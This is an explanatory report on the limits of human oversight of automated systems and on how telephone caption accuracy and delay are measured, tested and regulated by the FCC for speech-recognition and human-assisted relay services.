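Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that an oversight rule can do harm even when the reviewer does not make the decisions worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed policies requiring human oversight of software used in government decisions and concluded that people generally cannot provide that oversight. The policies still make faulty software easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any objection by saying that a person has the final word. The public then feels safer than it is, and neither the agency nor the supplier has to fix the software.

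Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it, give evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and let the public review the case. The FDA tried something similar with Sedasys when it asked for a study of how often an anesthesia professional had to rescue a patient. Poland's job centers, where staff hardly ever changed the software's result, fit his criticism better. His argument is therefore strongest against untested rules, and it does not show that human oversight always fails.

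Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines several accidents involving automated systems, including Air France 447, and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. According to a summary of her work by EPIC, an ethnographers' organization, the human in an automated system may absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

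The human operator sometimes makes a serious mistake, as the Air France co-pilots did. Elish worries that people then hold the operator responsible for a system that he or she had only limited control over. A company that can blame its operator also has less reason to redesign the system to make it safer. A regulator can reduce this problem by counting a failed takeover as a failure of the whole service, which would make the provider answerable for the warnings, staffing and training.

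### What helps

Companies often respond to these problems with training. What they teach matters, because skill at the underlying task seems to protect people better than familiarity with the software. Among the programmers, beginners fixed 16.7 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced ones 57.1 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In a randomized trial of doctors trained to use AI, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong advice still lowered the doctors' diagnostic accuracy.

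Practice also has to be varied. The pilots who had sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings at their airlines did no better in the simulator than the others. One likely reason, according to a NASA presentation, is that airlines practice each kind of abnormal event with a single example. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, perhaps on computer-based simulators. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) links too little hand-flying to several accidents and proposes a program to maintain the skill.

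Telling people what they have missed may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects the programmers fixed then rose from 27.8 to 51.4 percent. They chose better what to check, though they did not check more often. They had also had more practice by then, and at least one had begun to suspect a trap, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement. Staff who review real decisions may never learn which errors they missed.

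Alerts work well for failures the machine can detect, but any extra vigilance they produce may not last. When a silent defect came immediately after an announced failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. In a second group, where one correct task came in between, participants fixed it in only 1 of 11 cases. The second group had only six people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Time is another constraint. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Making the repair took some of the extra time, but participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judges reviewers by speed or visible activity could discourage these pauses. Green made a similar point about overseers with many cases and a tight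 schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

People and machines can also work well together when the person can check the machine's output directly. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 percent without. The software marks a suspicious spot, and the doctor can look at the bowel itself before deciding what to do. Results in everyday practice have been less consistent, and Zhou's own hospital found no benefit.

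### When a fallback person adds reliability

A human fallback is most likely to make a service more reliable when the person can see or hear the machine's input as well as its output. A doctor looking at the bowel can reject a false mark from the machine, but someone who sees only a fluent caption or a credit score has little to check it against. The person must also be better than the machine at the cases they receive. Otherwise, a better machine or a second, independent system would be a safer fallback.

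The person taking over needs enough time to understand the situation and regain control, even if they respond more slowly than average. If there isn't enough time, the service needs a safe state that it can hold until the person is ready.

The person also needs to work without the machine often enough to keep the skill. Under American rules, private pilots lose the right to fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but they lose the right to fly by instruments after only six months. Instrument flying requires more of the mental skills that fade quickly. Few other jobs have even a rough limit like this, and the colonoscopy studies do not establish one for doctors.

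As automation improves, people have less of this work to share. If a service hands people 100 cases a day, a team of ten gets ten cases each, while a team of 50 gets two each. The smaller team will stay in better practice, but it is more likely to be busy when several failures happen at once. An employer can keep a larger team in practice by giving it ordinary cases to handle without the machine, but it then pays people for work that software could do. To check whether that is enough practice, the employer or regulator can plant known faults in the work, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, and count how many the staff catch and correct.

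## How caption quality is measured and what tests have found

To find out whether human captioners improve telephone captions, testers play speech through a captioning service and compare the captions with a correct transcript. They usually measure how many words are wrong and how late they appear. In the tests that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has relied on since 2020, automatic speech recognition (ASR) has mostly done better on both measures than services with communications assistants (CAs). Those tests give much less evidence about calls that go badly or people whose speech is harder to recognize.

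### Counting the wrong words

Word error rate (WER) compares the captions with what the speaker actually said:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Word error rate (WER) is (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*, where *S* is the number of spoken words that the captions replace with other words, *D* the number they leave out, *I* the number they add, and *N* the number of words spoken. A company that reports 95 percent accuracy often means a WER of 5 percent. WER can exceed 100 percent because captions can contain more errors than there were spoken words. In an example from MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), a speaker says "Hello" and the screen reads "Hi Ho", which is two errors for one spoken word, or a WER of 200 percent. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, runs the FCC's National Test Lab and convened the working group of captioning companies, disability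 advocates and researchers that wrote the report.

Suppose the doctor who prescribed the blood thinner gives fuller instructions: "Take one tablet every morning with food, and remember that you can't take ibuprofen with it, even for a headache." That is 20 words, and two services might caption them like this:

| Caption | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet every morning with food, and remember that you can take ibuprofen with it, even for a headache. | "can't" became "can" | 1/20 = 5% |
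| Take one tablet each morning with food, and remember you can't take ibuprofen with it, even for headache. | "every" became "each"; "that" and "a" are missing | 3/20 = 15% |

The caption that could cause a dangerous bleed has a third of the word error rate (WER) of the clumsy caption, even though the clumsy one gives the patient all the advice she needs.

The working group's scoring rules also give equal weight to errors that differ in seriousness. Scorers ignore capital letters, punctuation, and whether a caption keeps or drops an "um", and they accept "eight thirty" for "8:30". They count "there" for "their" as one error, and they count a wrong digit in a pharmacy's telephone number as one error too, because they treat the ten-digit number as a single word. A reader will probably understand the caption despite the misspelling, but if she dials the wrong number she will reach a stranger.

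WER is still used because it costs little, is easy to explain and gives the same result each time. MITRE also points out that averaging over a large test partly makes up for its crudeness. A service that drops many unimportant words will probably drop some important ones too.

### Timing the captions

Caption delay is the time a user waits for each word:

delay = time the word appears on the screen − time the user hears it

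To measure caption delay, the working group would time a word from when the user's phone finishes playing it until the whole word is on the screen. Testers would time at least 20 words in a call of 20 words or more, and at least four words a minute in calls longer than two minutes. They would choose the words in advance from the beginning, middle and end of each speaker's turn, then report the median delay and how much the delays varied.

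Corrections make caption delay harder to measure. If the screen shows "can" after two seconds and changes it to "can't" after six, the working group would record a two-second delay and track the correction separately. When the FCC proposed its own definitions in *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021), it saw a risk that timing the first version would reward providers for rushing out inaccurate captions, and that timing the final version would penalize them for fixing mistakes.

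Under the FCC's proposed definition of WER, testers would score only the captions that arrive within the permitted delay. If the limit were five seconds, the correction to "can't" would arrive too late to count.

Caption delay matters because people on the telephone expect a quick reply, usually within a second. If someone speaks at 150 words a minute, a caption that arrives ten seconds late is 25 words behind. A patient using captions may still be reading about her tablets when her doctor asks about allergies, and the doctor may take her silence for confusion or a dropped call.

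### Good averages and bad calls

Imagine 100 calls of equal length. On 90 of them the captions have a WER of 2 percent, and on the other ten they have a WER of 32 percent. The average is:

(90 × 2% + 10 × 32%) / 100 = 5%

The company can truthfully report 95 percent accuracy, even though nearly a third of the words are wrong on one call in ten. A company with a word error rate (WER) of exactly 5 percent on every call would report the same figure. The median is even more misleading, because the middle call has a WER of only 2 percent.

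The bad calls may fall repeatedly on the same users rather than at random. A user whose doctor has an accent that the software handles badly could get poor captions every time she calls the office, even while the company's average stays at 95 percent.

A regulator could tell the two companies apart by asking for both their average accuracy and the share of calls that fell below a set minimum. If the minimum were 90 percent, the first company would report that one call in ten fell short, and the second would report none.

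WER does not reflect whether errors are clustered within a call. Ten wrong words spread over five minutes may leave nearly every sentence readable, while ten in a row can wipe out a whole instruction about dosage. The FCC Disability Advisory Committee's *Methods for Assessing the Quality of IP Captioned Telephone Service (IPCTS)* (2017) called for research on whether errors close together confuse and frustrate users more, and whether understanding gets worse as a call goes on.

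### Giving serious errors more weight

Several measures try to make the ibuprofen error count for more than a missing "a". The NER model, which comes from live television subtitling, takes its name from its formula:

NER = (*N* − *E* − *R*) / *N*

*N* is again the number of words. *E* stands for edition errors, where the captioner leaves out or shortens information, and *R* for recognition errors, where the captions contain the wrong words. Each minor error takes off a quarter of a point, each standard error half a point and each serious error a full point.

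The caption that tells the patient she can take ibuprofen has one serious error, so it scores (20 − 1)/20, or 95 percent. The clumsy but safe caption has three minor errors, for a total deduction of 0.75 points, so it scores 96.25 percent. NER therefore rates the safe caption higher, but by only 1.25 percentage points, and both scores look respectable.

VIME classifies errors by how they would appear to the person reading. Its name stands for visible, invisible, minor and essential:

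| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The text is confusing enough to draw attention to itself | "ibuprofen" becomes "I be proven" |
| Invisible | The sentence still reads well and fits the conversation, but its meaning has changed | "can't" becomes "can" |
| Minor | A single isolated error leaves the meaning clear | "every" becomes "each" |
| Essential | A name, number, date or similar detail is wrong but looks plausible | A 3:15 appointment becomes 3:50 |

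These categories come closer to what matters on a telephone call, where a user who sees nonsense can ask the other person to repeat it. However, the result depends on the weights, which VIME does not fix. The clumsy caption, with its three minor errors, scores much better than the dangerous one if an invisible error counts as much as ten minor ones, but worse if it counts as much as two.

NER and VIME also depend on human judges, who may disagree. Captioning companies once proposed counting only "major" errors, meaning those that significantly alter, obscure or reverse what the speaker meant. In response, the FCC asked whether the benefit would justify the cost of sorting every error and the likely disputes over which were major.

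Automatic-Caption Evaluation (ACE), from the Rochester Institute of Technology, replaces the judges with software. A language model estimates how easily a reader could guess the missing or garbled word from its context, and how much the caption's word differs in meaning from the spoken one. In "I am not allergic to penicillin", dropping "am" and dropping "not" each give a WER of 17 percent, but ACE scores the loss of "not" as worse. In one study, 30 deaf and hard of hearing people compared captions with identical WERs and preferred the ones that ACE rated more highly.

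The advantage may be smaller over a whole test. MITRE reports that early research found a close correlation between ACE and WER. One measure can judge single sentences better than another and still rank most services in the same order. With AI-based tools, it may also be impossible to find out why a caption received its score, which would make it hard for a company to contest a bad result.

A simpler method is to count errors only in important words, such as drug names. This would catch "I be proven" but miss the dangerous error in the ibuprofen caption, because that error is in one of the most common words in English.

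### What a better measure would have to do

The working group proposed using WER until someone finds a better measure, and it set four requirements for a replacement. The new measure must agree more closely than WER with people's judgments, averaged over a whole test. If users consistently preferred one service but another scored better on WER, the new measure should give the better score to the service users preferred. It must give the same captions the same score every time, which is difficult for a panel of judges unless the definitions are strict. It must work equally well for different topics and kinds of captioning, so that a medical call does not score badly merely because its words are long. It must also be affordable for hundreds of test calls.

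Two further criteria are optional. Scores should remain comparable when the measure changes, and ordinary people should be able to understand them. The group worried that users might think all the captions were nearly perfect if every service scored between 97 and 99 percent on a measure when their accuracy by WER ranged from 85 to 95 percent.

These criteria favor WER somewhat, because it already meets all of them except agreement with human judgment. The Global Alliance of Speech-to-Text Captioning objected to using WER alone. It argued that a measure that does not account for the importance of a missing "not" cannot show whether people have equal access to the telephone. Eight working group members, including representatives of disability organizations, InnoCaption and ClearCaptions, endorsed its statement. Six of the eight had also supported WER as a temporary measure, so the disagreement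 was mainly about relying on it alone.

The group admitted that a larger weakness in its work was not having surveyed many users. A person in a busy conference call may care most about speed, while someone discussing medicine with a doctor may prefer to wait for the right word. Without evidence from users, nobody can say how much accuracy is worth a second of delay. The group also agreed unanimously that the quality needed for functional equivalence might not be achievable yet by any measure.

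### How to run a fair test

The working group agreed unanimously on a testing method that does not depend on WER and could be used with other measures later. It begins with choosing the recordings. If three-quarters of real calls are residential, three-quarters of the test calls should be too. The speakers should include elderly people, children under eight and people with deaf accents, and the calls should cover different telephones, background noise and poor connections. Emergency calls are rare but should make up a larger share of the test than of real calls, because errors in them can do so much harm.

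Privacy rules severely limit the study of real relay calls, so nobody knows exactly what a typical call sounds like, and testers would have to estimate the mix of calls to include. If a company said it often handled an accent the test left out, researchers could run a separate study to see whether the standard test predicted the company's performance on that accent.

Speakers would play roles without a script, so that they hesitated and interrupted themselves naturally. The testers would keep the recordings secret and avoid any that a company had used to tune its software. They would place each call through the telephone network under conditions as similar as possible for every provider. Under the FCC's own proposed guidelines, CAs should also be unable to recognize a test call, since they might try harder on it.

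Scorers compare captions with a reference transcript that lists acceptable alternatives. If a speaker could have said either "I just want to" or "I just wanted to", scorers accept both. Several people score the same call independently to check that they agree. An organization with no ties to the providers runs the test and publishes each provider's average and the variation around it. Each provider sees its own results and can challenge them before a separate independent body. The group advised against basing policy on differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

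The number of calls in a test matters most for finding rare problems. If one call in ten goes badly, a test of five randomly chosen calls has a 59 percent chance of including no bad ones (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). With 30 calls, the chance falls to about 4 percent.

The working group found no reliable way to score captions for sounds other than speech, such as a siren or a crying baby. It suggested surveying which services try to describe them. A sign that the line is silent would also be useful, because it would help users tell a pause in the conversation from a caption failure.

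### Callers who have only the text

In its January 2026 notice, the FCC asked whether Internet Protocol Relay (IP Relay) needs a stricter accuracy standard than captioned telephones, because most IP Relay users cannot check the text by ear. The automated providers use the same automatic speech recognition engines for both services.

A rough calculation shows how much being able to hear some of the call could help. If the captions get a share *e* of the words wrong and the user corrects a share *h* of those errors by ear, the remaining errors are *e* × (1 − *h*). With a WER of 5 percent, a user who corrects half the errors is left with 2.5 percent, while someone who hears nothing is left with the full 5 percent. IP Relay captions would therefore need a WER of 2.5 percent to leave both users equally well informed. The real benefit of hearing is probably smaller, because noise on the line makes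 the same words harder for both the user and the software to recognize.

The right limit on delay could also differ for IP Relay, because users type each answer and the conversation is already slow. The FCC asked whether this calls for a different standard but did not say whether it should be stricter or looser. An extra second might be less noticeable at that pace, or it might be harder for the other party to tolerate.

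In automated IP Relay, a synthetic voice also has to speak the user's words, and the FCC has no numerical standard for it. The existing rule requires only that CAs speak clearly and articulately. InnoCaption describes its voices as natural-sounding and lets users choose among them. Nagish says it picks voices that are easy to understand and makes them pause longer at a period than at a comma. These statements describe the products and are not test results.

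One method the FCC suggested is to have a panel of outside listeners identify what the voice says. The testers could then apply the WER formula, using the user's typed text as the correct transcript. If the user types the name of a drug and half the panel writes down something else, the voice has a problem that a general rating for pleasantness would miss. Listeners could rate naturalness separately. Testers could also measure the delay between when the user sends a message and when the voice starts speaking, because someone who answers the phone and hears nothing may hang up.

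Using ASR instead of the panel would be cheaper, but software might recognize a synthetic voice that people find hard to follow. The two directions are also worth testing together. If 97 percent of the user's questions and 95 percent of the replies get through correctly, a question and its answer both get through correctly about 92 percent of the time.

### The research behind the 2018 ruling

The FCC first accepted captioning by software alone in June 2018. It explained in *IP CTS Modernization and Reform* (2018) that automatic speech recognition had become more accurate, was faster and more private than a human communications assistant, and could keep working when severe weather closed a call center. Much of the argument since then has been about the evidence for accuracy, which came from research by MITRE.

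The fullest criticism of MITRE's tests is in the Clear2Connect Coalition's *Misuse of Internet Protocol (IP) Captioned Telephone Service* (2019). The coalition's members included the National Association of the Deaf, the Hearing Loss Association of America and several veterans' groups. The coalition wrote that MITRE had not tested calls in real time and had used only adult male speakers and good audio. It also objected that the test calls covered few subjects, that the group of users was small and unrepresentative, that MITRE counted only misspelled and missing words as errors, and that nobody had independently reviewed the results.

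Those limits are serious because the service's users often telephone their grandchildren. But most of the specific complaints came from a December 2017 filing by the captioning company CaptionCall. The filing predated the ruling by six months and concerned earlier phases of the research, so the complaints may not apply to everything the FCC considered. It is better documented that MITRE itself, in its summary of the second phase in 2016, recommended more usability testing of ASR, not immediate adoption.

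The FCC's advisory committee had raised similar concerns in October 2017, after seeing summaries of MITRE's work. It asked for peer review, larger samples, and natural conversations in which two people take turns. When the FCC began certifying fully automated providers in 2020, the Clear2Connect Coalition again objected that MITRE had tested under ideal laboratory conditions.

Every kind of captioning probably scores better in ideal conditions, since CAs also benefit from a clear voice on a clear line. To show that the laboratory results misled the FCC about the choice between software and CAs, the critics would need evidence that software loses more accuracy than CAs do when conditions get worse. The coalition argued that this was likely but had no measurements to prove it.

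### Software and assistants in the National Test Lab

The later tests compared the two directly. In April 2021, when the FCC conditionally certified ClearCaptions to offer fully automated captions, it published results from the National Test Lab. The lab had played five call scripts through the company's software and set the results beside those of CA-assisted providers:

| Measure | ClearCaptions, software only | CA-assisted providers, average |
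|---|---|---|
| Median WER, lowest to highest across call scenarios | 3.5% to 14.8% | 8.9% to 19.5% |
| Median delay, lowest to highest across call scenarios | 2.8 to 6.1 seconds | 5.2 to 17.8 seconds |

Software had better best and worst results than the CA-assisted providers for both errors and delay. In its worst scenario, the software got about one word in seven wrong, compared with about one in five for the CA-assisted providers in theirs. At 150 words a minute, the longest delay would leave the user about 15 words behind the speaker with the software and about 44 words behind with the CA-assisted providers.

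The way CAs worked at the time may explain much of the gap. A CA who repeated each sentence for speech recognition software needed time to listen and speak, and could fall behind a fast talker or skip words to catch up. The software could then transcribe the CA's words incorrectly. ClearCaptions' software transcribed the caller's speech directly, without a CA repeating it.

The FCC described the results as comparable to those of three companies it had certified in 2020, but the error rates varied a good deal:

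| Company | WER across call scenarios, software only |
|---|---|
| MachineGenius | 2.7% to 8.2% |
| InnoCaption | 4.2% to 12.0% |
| ClearCaptions | 3.5% to 14.8% |
| Clarity | 6.3% to 35.9% |

Clarity's error rate in its worst scenario was more than one word in three, nearly twice the worst average for CA-assisted providers. ASR services therefore differ greatly in quality, and a good result for one company is weak evidence about another. The lab tested the companies separately, so small differences in the table may mean little.

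ClearCaptions also ran its own comparison. It made 600 test calls from ten scripts, half with software and half with CAs, and varied the type of call, the accent and the sound quality. Software had the higher average accuracy on nine of the ten scripts and gave more consistent results on all of them. The company estimated that any one call had a 73.65 percent chance of better captions with software. These results agree with the lab's but deserve less weight, because ClearCaptions wanted permission to use the software.

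The consultancy Cositics, which ClearCaptions hired, used a method that separates errors by their effect on meaning. It compared the software with an industry average for CA-assisted captions:

| Average result | ClearCaptions, software only | CA-assisted industry average |
|---|---|---|
| Vital details missing | 0.32 | 1.69 |
| Vital details changed | 2.69 | 3.56 |
| All words missing | 0.51 | 2.82 |
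| Overall accuracy | 98.3% | 97.5% |

The software left out far fewer words, which fits the idea that CAs skipped some to keep up. Its advantage was much smaller for changed details, where a wrong word replaces the right one and alters the meaning, such as "can" for "can't". The software made fewer vital errors overall, but changed details made up about 89 percent of them, compared with 68 percent in CA-assisted captions.

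The accuracy figures also show why the working group worried about inflated scores. Cositics rated the software at 98.3 percent, while the lab's error rates imply 85.2 to 96.5 percent for the same company's service. Cositics did not count errors that left the meaning intact, and the two organizations used different calls, so a Cositics score for one provider cannot be usefully compared with a lab score for another.

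The FCC has continued to use the lab for new applicants. The FCC's *2024 TRS History Docket* (2024) records that in January 2024 the agency conditionally certified Global Caption (for prisons and jails), Nagish and Rogervoice to provide fully automated captioning. In its January 2026 notice, the FCC cited tests of these companies and a fourth, NexTalk, and concluded that ASR captions generally equal or beat the combined results of existing providers on speed or accuracy. A service could meet that description by being faster but somewhat less accurate. The notice also says that ASR frequently approaches or surpasses the accuracy of human captioning, which allows for cases where it falls short.

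### What the lab results leave out

The published comparison for ClearCaptions gives medians for each scenario, which describe an ordinary call but do not show how bad the worst calls were. It used five scripts, too few to represent the range of real conversations. Because the lab used word error rate (WER), its figures count a lost "not" the same as a lost filler word or "the". The Cositics test partly fills that gap, but only for one company.

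None of these figures measures whether the user understood the call. A user may follow a conversation with 10 percent of the words wrong, or misunderstand it because of a single wrong word. In 2017 the advisory committee asked for research on how many errors and how much delay people could tolerate and still follow a call, and the working group was still asking for it in 2024.

The results are also several years old. Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2021, so the lab's figures for software are a poor guide to its accuracy now. The comparison with CAs is dated too, because some CAs now correct text that the software produces directly from the caller's voice. They start from better captions than earlier CAs did and don't have to repeat every sentence. A fair comparison today would test current software with and without a CA correcting it, on the same calls.

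### Accents, dialects and speech disabilities

Companies that employ CAs argue that people still handle unusual speech better than software does. Hamilton Relay told the FCC in 2024 that ASR continued to have major difficulties when a speaker's accent, dialect or speech pattern differed from standard American English (Communications Daily, 2024). Hamilton supplies CAs and was arguing to keep them, and its statement was not a test result. But there is independent evidence that software has served some groups much worse than others.

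In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35 percent for the Black speakers and 19 percent for the white speakers. About a fifth of the excerpts from Black speakers had at least half the words wrong, against about 2 percent of those from white speakers. These error rates are out of date, and the gap may have narrowed. The results still show that averages can mislead, because a test with mostly white speakers would have hidden most of the failures.

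Error rates also depend on how well the speakers know each other. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft compared software with professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). When strangers discussed a set topic, the software had a WER of 5.8 percent and the transcribers 5.9 percent. When friends and relatives talked freely, the rates nearly doubled, to 11.0 and 11.3 percent. A test that used only conversations between strangers would therefore overstate the quality of captions on calls to family. The transcribers could replay the recording, which a CA on a live call cannot do.

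Software has since become better at transcribing people with speech disabilities, partly because researchers have collected more recordings to train it on. The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge gave competing teams more than 400 hours of speech from over 500 people with conditions that affect their speech. The best system reached a WER of 8.11 percent, which is within the range the National Test Lab found for ordinary callers in 2021, although the challenge recordings were not telephone calls. That system had also been trained for this kind of speech. A general captioning service may not have been, and users have no easy way to find out.

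For a rule about human assistants, the important comparison is between software alone and a CA listening to the same speaker. A CA may also struggle with a strong accent or slurred speech, but one who understands the speaker can repeat the words in a voice the software already handles well, or correct the text from context. If the CA cannot understand the speaker, the software may do just as well alone. The studies of accents and dialects tested software without a CA, so they show whose speech gets worse captions but not how much a CA would help. ClearCaptions' own test included four accents, but the FCC's order does not give separate results for each.

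The elderly callers, poor lines and background noise in the working group's plan matter for the same reason. Many captioned telephone users are old, and so are many of the people they call. A service could show whether the software performs poorly for particular speakers or telephones by reporting the WER for each group and for the worst tenth of calls within it.

### Words that nobody said

Some speech recognition software occasionally produces whole phrases that have no basis in the audio. The software works partly by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce a fluent sentence even when the audio contains little recognizable speech.

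In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured how often Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, invents text. They used recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained an invented phrase or sentence, and 38 percent of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or made false associations. Inventions were more common in recordings with long stretches without speech, which often occur when someone has trouble finding words.

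The researchers collected those transcripts in 2023, and developers have worked on the problem since. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the invented text in a later version of the model to three of the 20 attention heads in its decoder, the part that writes the words. Attention heads determine which information the model uses for each word. Retraining those three on recordings without speech cut invented text during such recordings by more than 80 percent and raised the WER on ordinary speech by less than 0.1 percentage points. Both studies concern one family of models, and other captioning engines may behave differently.

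WER counts each invented word as an insertion, but a test will find few of them if it uses only recordings of continuous, clear speech. A real call to a doctor's office may include several minutes on hold, a receptionist who covers the phone to speak to a colleague, and a patient who pauses to look for her prescription. Testers would need to include such periods and check that the screen stays blank.

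## How a caption quality standard is set and enforced

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has certified companies to caption calls by software alone since 2020, but it sets no numerical limit on errors or delay in the captions, whether they come from software or from communications assistants (CAs). The FCC proposed limits in 2020 but left the numbers blank, and in 2026 it was still asking how to choose them. Meanwhile, it has decided company by company who may offer automated relay, under rules it wrote largely with human operators in mind.

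### Certification before standards

In 2018 the FCC ruled that captioning by automatic speech recognition (ASR) alone counted as a relay service, and that the TRS Fund could pay for it if the captions met the existing minimum standards for relay. Section 225 defines relay by what users can do with it and requires the FCC to encourage better technology. Most human captioners were already speaking into ASR software, so the FCC reasoned that removing the captioner did not change the basic function of the service.

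The FCC set no accuracy test for the software. It authorized its Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau to judge each application on the company's evidence. The bureau could also make a certification conditional. The FCC expected to gather data for further rules once companies were captioning real calls.

The bureau certified MachineGenius, Clarity and InnoCaption in this way in 2020, and ClearCaptions in April 2021. ClearCaptions planned to start by using software only when all its CAs were busy, then use it for a growing share of calls. Its conditional certification lasted up to two years, during which the FCC required it to report complaints every quarter, identify the calls that software had captioned alone, and disclose any change of ASR supplier. Officials could visit without notice or ask for more test results. If they refused full certification, the conditional certification would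 end 35 days later.

The order gave no error rate at which ClearCaptions would fail. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration told the manufacturer of the sedation machine Sedasys in advance how many rescues would count as failure. ClearCaptions had to report complaints regularly, but not measurements of accuracy. Complaints are a poor substitute because users can complain only about errors they notice.

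Consumer groups had wanted the FCC to write standards that applied equally to people and software before it certified anyone. But by 2021 they said they would not specifically oppose applicants whose quality was similar to that of companies already certified. The earlier companies' test results became an informal benchmark. It was a loose one, because Clarity's software had got more than a third of the words wrong in its worst test scenario.

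### What a provider has to prove today

Every internet-based relay provider must explain in its application how it will meet each minimum standard. These are the main ones for captioned calls:

| Subject | Rule in force | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for captioning to start | The provider must answer 85% of calls within ten seconds, measured daily | Yes |
| Transcription speed | At least 60 words a minute | Yes |
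| Accuracy | Typing, grammar and spelling must be "competent", and the text "verbatim" | No |
| Caption delay | Captions must keep up with the other party's speech | No |
| Reliability | Backup systems must match those of an ordinary telephone exchange | No |

The 85 percent rule is the most precise, but it does not limit how long the remaining 15 percent of callers wait. On a day with 1,000 calls, 150 callers may wait longer than ten seconds, by any amount. The rule also counts calls handled by software and by CAs together. If software takes 80 of every 100 calls and starts at once, the provider meets the rule even if only five of the other 20 callers reach a CA within ten seconds. The FCC made ClearCaptions report the two kinds of call separately, but still judged compliance on the total.

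The speed requirement of 60 words a minute comes from the rules for CAs who type. People often speak at about 150 words a minute, so a captioner typing every word at the minimum speed would fall 90 words further behind with each minute of continuous speech. Any usable speech recognition system would probably meet the requirement. ClearCaptions showed that its software did by playing it recordings made to test stenographers.

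The FCC reads "verbatim" as a ban on intentionally changing what someone said, unless the user asks for a summary, so a misheard word does not violate the rule. To assess caption quality, the bureau relied on tests by the National Test Lab, by ClearCaptions and by a consultancy the company had hired. It found these tests sufficient but did not state what result would have been too poor.

The FCC has also never said how many seconds captions may lag behind speech. It said in 2007 that if captions fall too far behind, the company is at some point no longer providing relay and the Fund will not pay for the call.

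As evidence of reliability, ClearCaptions cited its ASR supplier's promise to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep the system running 99.99 percent of the time, which would allow about four minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The supplier had also gone a year without a complete outage. Users can therefore be fairly confident that captions will appear, but much less confident that they will be accurate.

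### The 2020 proposal

The FCC proposed limits on caption delay and errors in the fall of 2020 but left the numbers blank. Under the draft rule, a provider's average caption delay could be "no greater than [X.X] seconds" and its average word error rate (WER) "no more than [XX.X%]". The FCC asked the public to help it choose the numbers. Comments closed in April 2021, and the FCC certified ClearCaptions 11 days later.

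The proposal also covered the existing rule on waiting times. Software can start captioning almost immediately, so the FCC asked whether to hold every provider to that speed. A company that preferred CAs could let software caption the start of a call until a CA became free. The caller would have some text from the beginning, though she might not know when the CA took over.

The FCC never adopted the proposed limits. In late 2024 the bureau nevertheless conditionally certified InnoCaption and Nagish to provide fully automatic Internet Protocol Relay (IP Relay). A coalition of accessibility advocates and researchers welcomed the wider choice but raised concerns about how the software would perform on real calls and asked for objective measures.

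In January 2026 the FCC responded to that request by asking whether it could adapt its future limits for captioned telephones to IP Relay, who should test the service and what should happen to a company that failed. This time it did not propose a limit, even one with the number left blank. The same notice proposed to simplify certification, currently the main occasion for examining a provider's quality. According to the FCC's *CGB Announces Comment Dates for Internet-Based TRS Modernization NPRM* (2026), comments were due April 16 and replies May 18.

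### Decisions since May 2026

Three weeks after the second deadline, the bureau gave Nagish full certification for both captioned telephone service and IP Relay. Under the FCC's *Grant of Certification for Nagish, Inc* (2026), the certification is valid for five years, until June 9, 2031. The bureau had made the earlier certifications conditional so that it could observe the service in operation, because Nagish was new and relied entirely on software. In lifting the conditions, the bureau cited the company's descriptions of its service, ownership, staff and complaint procedures, its promise to file annual reports, and its explanation of how it would meet the minimum standards.

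The decision gives no error rate or caption delay for either service. The bureau had some evidence on accuracy because the National Test Lab had tested Nagish's captions before the 2024 certification. But the decision does not show whether two years of real calls confirmed the test results.

Other automated providers have made slower progress:

| Company | Service | First conditional certification | Present position |
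|---|---|---|---|
| InnoCaption | Captioned telephone, with or without CAs | 2020 for ASR-only captions | Full certification until December 2027 |
| Nagish | Captioned telephone and IP Relay | January and December 2024 | Full certification until June 2031 |
| Global Caption | Captioned telephone in prisons and jails | January 2024 | Conditional until June 2027 |
| Rogervoice | Captioned telephone | January 2024 | Conditional until January 2027 |

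InnoCaption took about two years to move from conditional to full certification (FCC, 2022). Global Caption and Rogervoice will each have spent about three years or more in the conditional stage, which is meant to last two. In the FCC's *Extension of Conditional Certification of Global Caption, Inc* (2026), the bureau said it needed more time. It was also considering the company's request to serve the general public, on which nobody had commented. The bureau gave the same reason in the FCC's *Extension of Conditional Certification of Rogervoice SAS* (2026), more than four years after Rogervoice first applied. Neither extension mentions a problem with the captions, so a long conditional period may reflect a slow review rather than doubts about quality.

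In August 2026 the FCC issued another relay order, but it concerned an obsolete data format for text telephones. Callers had used the format for no more than 87 minutes in three months of 2022. In August 2022 T-Mobile had asked the FCC to drop the requirement to support it, and no company or consumer group objected, yet the change took four years. A limit on caption errors would affect every provider and be much harder to agree on.

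### Current performance or what users need

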